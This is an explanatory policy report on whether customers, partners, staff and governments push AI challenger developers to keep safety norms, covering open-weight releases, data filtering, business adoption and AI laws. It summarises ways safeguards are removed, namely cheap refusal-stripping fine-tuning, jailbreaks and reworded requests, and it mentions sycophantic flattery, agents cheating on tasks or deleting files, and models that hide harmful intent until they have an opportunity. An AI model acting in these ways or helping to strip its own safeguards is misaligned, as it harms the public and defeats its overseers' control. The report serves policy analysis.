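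A challenger needs users quickly, and a free model attracts them. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Outsiders also improve the model at no cost to the developer. The same page lists three retrained versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 compressed ones, which are easier to run. But rivals benefit too. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained its first model, Inkling, partly on data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

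Publishing a model's weights pushes prices down, because any company with enough chips can then sell access to the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in August at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. But closed models can also be cheap, and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84.

A company that gives its model away has to earn money elsewhere. Z.ai sells subscriptions to its coding service, and Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how Meta could treat AI as a tool for its other businesses. The business case for publishing weights can change. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since revised) notes that Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights, after years of publishing its Llama models. OpenAI kept its best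 models closed but added an open-weight family, gpt-oss.

Governments also encourage openness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares Chinese and American policy. China supports open-source communities and helps build AI capacity abroad, especially in poorer countries. The United States also supports open-weight models at home, but its export policy is to offer partners a complete set of American technology.

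None of these motives requires a developer to neglect safety, but publishing weights may weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and uses it to cause harm.

### The norms an open-weight developer can keep

Developers can still test a model before releasing its weights, but the tests need to be stricter than for a closed model. Tse and colleagues, who work for Z.ai and the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, recommend measuring what a model can do after a skilled attacker has retrained it. They also want a lower danger threshold, because no filter will reduce the risk. The developer can publish the weights if the danger is broadly acceptable even in a modified copy, should restrict or stage the release if the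 danger is tolerable only with precautions, and should suspend the release if the danger is unacceptable.

Few developers have reported a test of this kind. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful use. Thinking Machines reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it similarly retrained copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and that these copies gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. Four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, also tested Inkling before its release.

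Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable, but it sets a standard that gets easier to meet whenever someone publishes a stronger model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable.

An open-weight developer can also publish its results as easily as any other developer. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model's card much shorter than he had come to expect from American companies. The GLM-5.3 card gives scores on 16 capability benchmarks and none from tests of the model's safeguards.

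Developers who publish weights can also stage a release, as long as the weights come last. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. The weights appeared on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

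*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested judge. The delay was also much shorter than Anthropic's four-month delay with its Mythos-class models. Still, Z.ai accepted a delay that many challengers have avoided.

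### The norms it loses

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by training it to reject malicious tasks, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work. Only the training is built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model.

A developer also cannot recall weights after publishing them. It can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work and a criminal has no reason to update. It can suspend people who abuse its own service, but the people it suspends can then download the model.

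Hosting platforms can take over some of this work by checking users' identities and monitoring use, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Model size also hinders misuse. Even the smallest usable version of GLM-5.3 needs 217 GB, a hardware requirement Cornelißen calls brutal. But a well-funded group has to strip out the safeguards only once and can then share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves.

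### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Much of the research on open-weight safety is about building protection into the weights. The obvious attack is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge resist only several hundred steps (small updates to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke such methods.

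Filtering the training data works better, because fine-tuning can't revive knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. In the stricter version, they removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, they checked some of the flagged documents with a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

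The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on questions related to biological weapons. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subjects, more than ten times what the earlier methods had withstood.

Even ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. Collecting good training material is probably harder. O'Brien and colleagues used a dataset of relatively harmless biology that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. A dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble, but nobody yet knows how good it would have to be.

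Filtering also removes knowledge from a model without removing its ability to use that knowledge when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it themselves, although a capable model might explain it to someone who couldn't understand it alone.

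The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it can't show how well filtering would protect a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. It also concerned factual knowledge, whereas filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing such text.

Hacking skills may be harder to keep out of a model by filtering its training data than knowledge of biology. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on a test of exploiting software flaws. All of that gain came from later training, so filtering the original data would not have prevented it. Z.ai deliberately included exercises in finding flaws and could have left them out, but it wrote in the model card that cyber capability grew "faster than we expected".

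Casper and colleagues conclude that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build enough resistance into a model to meaningfully hinder misuse. Thinking Machines also calls filtering out dangerous knowledge an open research question. A developer that publishes a dangerous model today therefore can't count on filtering to make it safe.

### The case for openness and the reply to it

Mistral's argument that users can add their own controls makes most sense for organisations with sensitive data or unusual needs. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) adds that developers can adapt open models to minority languages or to specialised work such as legal drafting.

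A closed model's restrictions can also hinder people defending against an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried using commercial American models to investigate. Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, which Axios identifies as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Outsiders can also inspect an open model more thoroughly. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. Closed models can have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undermined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20.

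Mistral told Axios that open, independently examined models are the check on concentrated power. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, also questions whether the most powerful systems should be left to a few companies. He doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

Critics can accept much of this and still object that the users who add controls are not the ones who pose the danger, since a filter that a hospital adds to its own copy of a model has no effect on a terrorist's copy. Careful users can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

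Developers can allow inspection without giving everyone the weights. They can give vetted researchers access, or let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's own computers. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, thinks hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness. Hosted fine-tuning has the weakness found in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the developer can monitor what customers do and end their access.

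Publishing weights spreads the power to use a model much further than the power to make one. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so users still depend on a few companies for the next version. Meta's change of course shows that a company can stop publishing its weights.

The two sides also disagree about how urgent the danger is. After the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it has a commercial reason to say this. In a more reassuring joint test by the American and British governments in July, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. But in Z.ai's own tests on the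 same benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, so the July result offers limited reassurance about newer models.

### Would complete openness slow the race?

Gan concludes that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. This conclusion seems to favour open developers.

In Gan's model, most of the pressure to hurry comes from the contest to be first. Complete openness removes that contest, because every discovery reaches every lab immediately and no lab can get ahead.

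Openness also removes a smaller pressure to hurry. Without sharing, each of the three racing labs keeps all the time it gains but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When the labs share their findings, one lab's extra research moves all three forward, but only a third as far as it would have moved that lab alone. The lab now gets a third of the time gained and counts a third of the hazard, so it balances the two as the whole industry would. The only reason left to hurry is the cost of receiving income later. In the model, the average share of computing power spent on capability research falls from 50% to 0.06%. A figure this extreme depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

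Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it publishes, and a lab that keeps some research private can still get ahead. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Open weights fall far short of this ideal even when they are released promptly, because they don't include the method for making the model. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group explains that DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model but not the data or training framework, so outsiders had to work out how to reproduce it.

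The leaders, meanwhile, keep their best models closed. This partial openness could even speed up the race. Published weights help followers catch up, as Kimi K2.5 helped Thinking Machines, but the prize for being first remains. In models of the race by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors who know the gap between them take less care as it narrows.

Gan's result also concerns the danger of losing control of AI and leaves out misuse, which is the main objection to open weights. Publishing every capability finding might slow the labs but also help someone build a weapon.

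### When openness is defection

Publishing weights doesn't break a safety norm by itself, but it does when the developer relies on safeguards that anyone can remove, or doesn't find out what the model can do without them. A developer can meet the same aim as a careful closed company if it tests a copy without safeguards, publishes the results and keeps the weights private when the danger is too great.

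Thinking Machines came close to this with Inkling, although its short model card gives outsiders little to check. DeepSeek and Mistral did not, as neither had published dangerous-capability tests of the model covered in the Future of Life Institute's index by June 2026. Releasing open weights did not prevent them from publishing such tests.

GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. Z.ai delayed the weights and then helped write a framework that recommends testing models in their most dangerous form. But the framework is general guidance and doesn't commit Z.ai to any particular limit. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3 after two weeks. Unless Z.ai publishes tests of a copy with its refusals removed, outsiders can't tell whether the two-week delay was long enough.

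## Do customers, partners and employees punish weak safety?

Customers and business partners punish AI developers for faults that cost them money or embarrass them. Apple made xAI change Grok after people used it to create sexual images of real women, and Microsoft delayed selling Grok 4 after the chatbot praised Hitler. There is much less evidence that anyone punishes weak protection against severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2026, more American businesses began paying xAI, and many heavily used Chinese models because they were cheap and worked well.

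### Faults that customers notice

Competition can fix some faults quickly, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025. ChatGPT had just started flattering its users absurdly. Customers complained, and OpenAI's chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day. Once one company solves a problem like this, its rivals have to solve it too.

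But pressure to improve doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough, and a single careless developer might cause a catastrophe. Adler pointed out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He wanted minimum standards for all developers as well as competition.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets do much more to prevent accidents involving a company's customers than accidents that harm outsiders. If a customer-service model invents a refund, the shop using it pays for the mistake and can switch to another model. But if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, the shop loses nothing and will probably never find out. On a Lawfare podcast, Adler called companies' efforts to avoid offending people "brand safety" and described this as a watered-down version of the problem.

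The best reply is that the two kinds of fault overlap, especially now that businesses use models as agents. An agent that cheats on a task or deletes another team's files is a bad product, and it has also escaped its operator's control in a small way. Buyers therefore have a selfish reason to prefer developers who can make models follow instructions, and some of what those developers learn may also apply to more dangerous models.

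This reply is fairly convincing for everyday misbehaviour by agents. It is weaker for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, because a buyer would see nothing wrong. It doesn't work for misuse by strangers, where customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, because strict ones also block some of their own harmless questions.

### What businesses pay for

Business spending seems at first to reward safety. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of what companies spend on access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the strongest safeguards in the tests, and Google's were weaker.

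However, Anthropic and OpenAI also had the most capable models, and Menlo's explanation is that "money follows capability". Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has no obvious reason to play down the appeal of safety. A fairer test is a developer with a poor safety record and an improving product, such as xAI.

The payments company Ramp can see what its business customers buy. Its sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a company as a user only if it paid for an AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3% of these businesses paid xAI in October, up from 4.1% in September. Anthropic had 44.8% and OpenAI 40.6%. Kharazian credits xAI's growth to its coding product and a popular new agent.

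xAI's number of paying businesses grew by more than half in one month, three months after it got an F for current harms in the Future of Life Institute's index. This doesn't prove that buyers were indifferent to safety. In September, xAI had advertised Grok 4.7's record scores for refusing malicious requests, and some buyers may have believed that its safety had improved. Many businesses also pay more than one developer, so they can try Grok for one job without trusting it with everything. The three shares add up to about 92%, although only 57% of the businesses paid for any AI.

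Payments are a poor measure of how much businesses use open-weight models, because the models can be downloaded for free. Startmag cites CNBC figures that measure use in tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a download figure that two US House committees published in November.

| What is counted | Share | Source |
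|---|---|---|
| Open-source models' share of business spending, 2026 | 4% | Menlo Ventures |
| Open-source models' share of business use, 2026 | 19% | Menlo Ventures |
| Chinese models' share of US companies' use of OpenRouter, weekly since 8 February 2026 | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% | Startmag |
| Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading open-model site over about a year | 41% | Bot Mutiny |

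If Menlo's two figures cover the same work, the same amount of use costs less than a fifth as much on an open-source model as on a closed one. The OpenRouter figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, since people use that service partly to compare prices and switch. Their share on OpenRouter has still risen sharply, from an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. Startmag, again citing CNBC, links the rise partly to OpenAI and Anthropic charging many businesses by use instead of a fixed subscription, which raised those businesses' bills.

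### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The most detailed evidence on why companies choose these models comes from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what companies told the lawmakers about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one would take up to six months. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer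 2, on a model from Moonshot.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to an April letter to Airbnb from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). DoorDash's technology chief said a Moonshot model was better as well as cheaper, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cites a *Financial Times* report that the start-up Lindy replaced all its Anthropic models with DeepSeek's V4. If that report is correct, a leading developer lost a customer to one of the developers with the least evidence of work on safety.

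These companies did guard against some risks. Because a data leak would hurt it, Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the chance of sending customers' data to China. By contrast, Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That matters a great deal if a criminal does it, but it makes no difference to a company that wants help with refunds.

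Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, was harsher, predicting that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Airbnb case suggests this is too sweeping.

The case studies also show two practical problems with relying on customers. First, Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing, so they could not demand better safeguards under a contract, and the developers would have lost no revenue from them in a boycott. Second, Cursor's users could hardly object to Moonshot's safety record before an independent developer worked out that Composer 2 used a Moonshot model. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", which would at least let buyers see which models a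 product contains.

The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal work and build up American alternatives, and their main worries are espionage and dependence on China. They chose the three companies as illustrations, not as a representative sample. But their account of why businesses adopt the models is believable, partly because they concede, awkwardly for their case, that no American developer offers the same mix of price, performance and flexibility.

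Large customers that do sign contracts could have more influence. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from companies on Ramp. If a few dozen of the biggest buyers required independent safety tests, a developer would have a strong reason to arrange them. A challenger hoping to win those buyers would have the same reason, but one that relies on small customers and free downloads would not.

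### What individual users reward

Users can evidently reward a company for a principled stand that makes the news, and Anthropic is one good example. After it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to Axios.

The surge in downloads is weaker evidence that consumers reward safety norms. Downloading an app is free, and many people may have been expressing a view about the Pentagon or the government. Anthropic had also just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and that did not stop the surge. A public quarrel with the Pentagon is easier to follow than safety policies, which few people read.

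Some of Grok's users want fewer safeguards. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) is based on 153 complaints obtained from the US consumer regulator, which had received 873 mentioning Grok. Many were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Several people were angry that Grok had started blocking images, videos or fiction they wanted, while one complained of disturbing pictures that included a child being harmed. People who write to a regulator aren't typical customers, and nobody has verified the complaints, but they suggest xAI can lose subscribers by tightening its safeguards as well as by leaving them loose.

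### App stores and cloud hosts

Apple and Microsoft have more power over xAI than any single customer does, because each controls a route to millions of people or thousands of businesses, and both have used that power.

The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent to three US senators in January 2026. Apple had found that Grok and X, Musk's social network, broke its rules on offensive content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then rejected another version of Grok and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later version, but NBC News found that users could still get around some restrictions by rewording their requests.

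This is the clearest case of a partner forcing a challenger to strengthen a safeguard. The fault was highly visible because users were posting the images on X. Politicians and campaigners were also demanding that Apple act, so it was responding to outside pressure as well as protecting its customers.

Microsoft's treatment of Grok 4 came closer to a proper safety check. Microsoft lets business customers use other companies' models through its Azure cloud service. It added DeepSeek's R1 unusually fast in early 2025, and added Grok 3 in May (Microsoft, *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). In July, days before Grok 4 launched, Grok posted a series of pro-Hitler messages. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reports that Microsoft spent the month attacking the new model to find its weaknesses. One source called some of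 the early results "very ugly". Microsoft offered the model to a handful of customers instead of launching it for everyone.

Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to all its Azure customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. In its announcement, Microsoft said it and xAI had spent a month working on safety. Microsoft switched on its own content filter by default and warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

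A large host can evidently find problems that ordinary customers would miss. But the host took extra care because of a public scandal, and its filter doesn't protect people who use Grok through xAI's own service. If hosts add the missing safeguards, a challenger may also feel less need to build its own.

Hosts also have a commercial reason to accept new models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 lands on Amazon Bedrock, putting xAI inside AWS's AI storefront* (2026) explains that Amazon's service for renting models becomes more useful to businesses with each leading developer that joins. Amazon added Grok 4.6 in August 2026, a month after xAI launched the previous model without a model card. Amazon may have tested Grok thoroughly in private, but the missing model card did not keep xAI off the service.

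### Insurers

An insurer could, in theory, care about the risks that customers ignore, because it would have to pay if an AI system harmed strangers. According to Trout, an insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect their practices, refuse to cover those that fall short, or make them bear part of any loss. It can also pay for safety research that benefits all its clients.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or settled for superficial safety checks. Whether insurance makes an industry safer depends on which effect is stronger. Trout thinks it can help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, where markets do the least to encourage safety.

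But ordinary policies typically exclude such disasters. Trout expects useful cover to develop only if governments require it, ideally through one specialised insurer that several large AI developers jointly own. The rules would stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, although that company did not fund the research.

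Challengers would be the hardest to reach without such a law. A start-up with few assets has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. A scheme designed around a few major developers could also miss a small newcomer or a company outside the country's jurisdiction.

### Staff

Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that a developer with weak safety should lose some of the people it wants to hire. He can describe candidates who chose Anthropic, but the candidates a challenger loses over safety are harder to identify. Someone who turns down xAI might object to its safety record, politics, hours or pay, and employers rarely publish why candidates rejected them.

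Resignations are more visible, but they don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones very well. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who left OpenAI, one of the leaders, called the global race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble". He was objecting to the whole industry's race, so moving to a rival would not have solved the problem. A company can also lose safety researchers and still improve its filters. By mid-2026, OpenAI's safeguards were among the strongest that outsiders had tested.

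Resignations can also weaken the pressure on a careless company. When a worried researcher leaves, the company loses expertise, but also someone who might have objected to the next release. The challengers have not published whistleblower policies, so employees who stay have less assurance that they can speak up safely. A laboratory in China that hires mainly local graduates has little reason to worry about candidates who would rather work in San Francisco.

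## Do governments push challengers to comply?

Governments have pushed challengers hard over data security, sexual images and political content, but much less over severe risks. The laws that cover severe risks apply to xAI and Meta but mostly not to the Chinese developers, partly because those companies are abroad and partly because they train their models so cheaply. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic, not one of the challengers, to withdraw a model.

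### Governments as customers

A government can insist on good safeguards before it buys AI, but there is little sign that the United States did so when it bought Grok. In July 2025, days after Grok posted its pro-Hitler messages, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September, the General Services Administration, which negotiates prices for federal agencies, made Grok available to them for 42 cents each. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Pentagon contract, and campaign groups led by Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government, but neither stopped the purchases.

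xAI earns almost nothing at 42 cents, but it can tell cautious private buyers that federal agencies use its product. A newcomer might otherwise have had to earn that kind of trust through better safety work. The White House did set conditions for buying AI in a July 2025 executive order, but they concerned truthfulness and political neutrality, not dangerous capabilities.

In February 2026, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic, a leader in AI, for declining to supply a version of Claude without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which meant that the department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. xAI, by contrast, agreed that the military could use Grok for any lawful purpose.

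These limits restrict what a customer may do with a model, so they differ from norms such as testing before release. A challenger could reasonably conclude from the dispute that the Pentagon, one of the world's largest customers, prefers suppliers who impose fewer conditions. But the dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon wants weak protection against biological weapons.

In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, mainly because they worried that users' data would end up in China. The bans gave DeepSeek no reason to improve its safeguards, because testing for biological risks would not have lifted them. They also did little to limit use of the model weights, which an American company can run on its own servers without sending anything to China. The two House committee chairs' proposal to keep Chinese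 models out of federal work would create the same problem, because it would exclude those models however well their developers tested them.

Government testing could give developers a better incentive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. If access to government contracts depended on such a test, DeepSeek could improve its chances by fixing these weaknesses.

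### Grok's sexualised images

The most forceful government action against a challenger concerned images made by Grok. In late 2025, people discovered that it would alter photographs of real people to remove their clothes. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the victims included children and that the images then spread across X. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

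Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok over the weekend before Britain opened its investigation, according to National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, demanded an explanation from X in early January and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. The European Commission and California's attorney general opened their own investigations later that month.

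On 9 January, X first restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, which left the fault in place for them. Five days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks. Musk, meanwhile, accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

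It is hard to tell which pressure mattered most, because Apple was also rejecting updates to Grok that month. The blocks and Apple's warning threatened to cut xAI off from users at once, while the investigations threatened fines that might come much later. I suspect the immediate threats mattered more.

The British case has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated on 14 October, lists the investigation as still open after nine months. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of a breach, which has to come before any fine. It had also narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside its assessment of the duties to protect children from harmful material, without making any findings on them.

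The page does record one change that X made in direct response to Ofcom, which found that some accounts could get past X's age checks and see pornography. X fixed this immediately, but Ofcom notes that the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the investigation.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the maximum is £18 million for any company with less than £180 million in such revenue. For serious and continuing breaches, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

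However, the law was a poor fit for an AI developer. The relevant duties apply to services where users share material with one another, so Ofcom investigated the company that runs X. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The British government has planned a ban on "nudification" tools, but Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that people have questioned whether it would cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

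Governments can therefore make a challenger change its product within weeks, at least when the harm is public and the victims can complain. Weak protection against biological weapons causes no visible harm until someone exploits it. xAI fixed much of the fault that had embarrassed it, but half a year later hundreds of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks still worked on Grok 4.5.

### Europe's law and its voluntary code

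The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document their models and have a copyright policy. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

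From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning €100 million a year, the maximum is 15% of revenue, so a small developer can lose a larger share of its revenue than a big one. This partly offsets the advantage a small company gets from having little to lose in a lawsuit.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission's first list of signatories contained no Chinese company.

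xAI accepted the chapter that matters most for severe risks and used some of its wording in the framework it published in June 2026. This is reasonably good evidence that European law influenced what a challenger wrote.

Signing is a poor guide to the rest of a developer's conduct, though. Meta published a detailed framework and tested Muse Spark against it without signing anything. Mistral signed everything, but the Future of Life Institute could find no published framework from the company by June 2026. Mistral may have sent one privately to the Commission, since the code mainly covers what developers show the regulator. If so, the law could be making Mistral more careful in ways that customers and rivals can't see or copy.

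### California, New York and the problem of thresholds

California's SB 53 may also have prompted a challenger, xAI, to update its framework. xAI published a new version two days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, review it every year and, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains, comply with it.

That last duty may have the unwelcome effect of encouraging developers to promise less, since the law punishes them for breaking their own promises. The attorney general can check whether a company kept to a precise limit, but can't easily tell whether it kept a promise to consider risks carefully. xAI dropped both of its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, though possibly for other reasons.

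The penalties are also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company required to publish a framework takes in just over $500 million a year, or $1 million about every 18 hours. If skipping a test lets a company release a model a month sooner, the fine alone is unlikely to deter it, although the publicity might.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes two thresholds in SB 53. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

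New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

| Rule | Training threshold | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | None |
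| California's duty to publish a framework | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million |
| California's duty to report critical incidents | 10²⁶ operations | None |
| New York's duty to publish a framework | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million |

The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the fixed costs of compliance, but it also exempts well-funded start-ups that have nothing to sell yet. Suppose a new company raises $2 billion and spends most of it training one enormous model. With no revenue in its first year, it would have to report critical incidents but wouldn't have to publish a framework, even if its model were among the most dangerous in the world. xAI can't use this exemption, because it merged with X in 2025 and the law counts affiliates' revenue.

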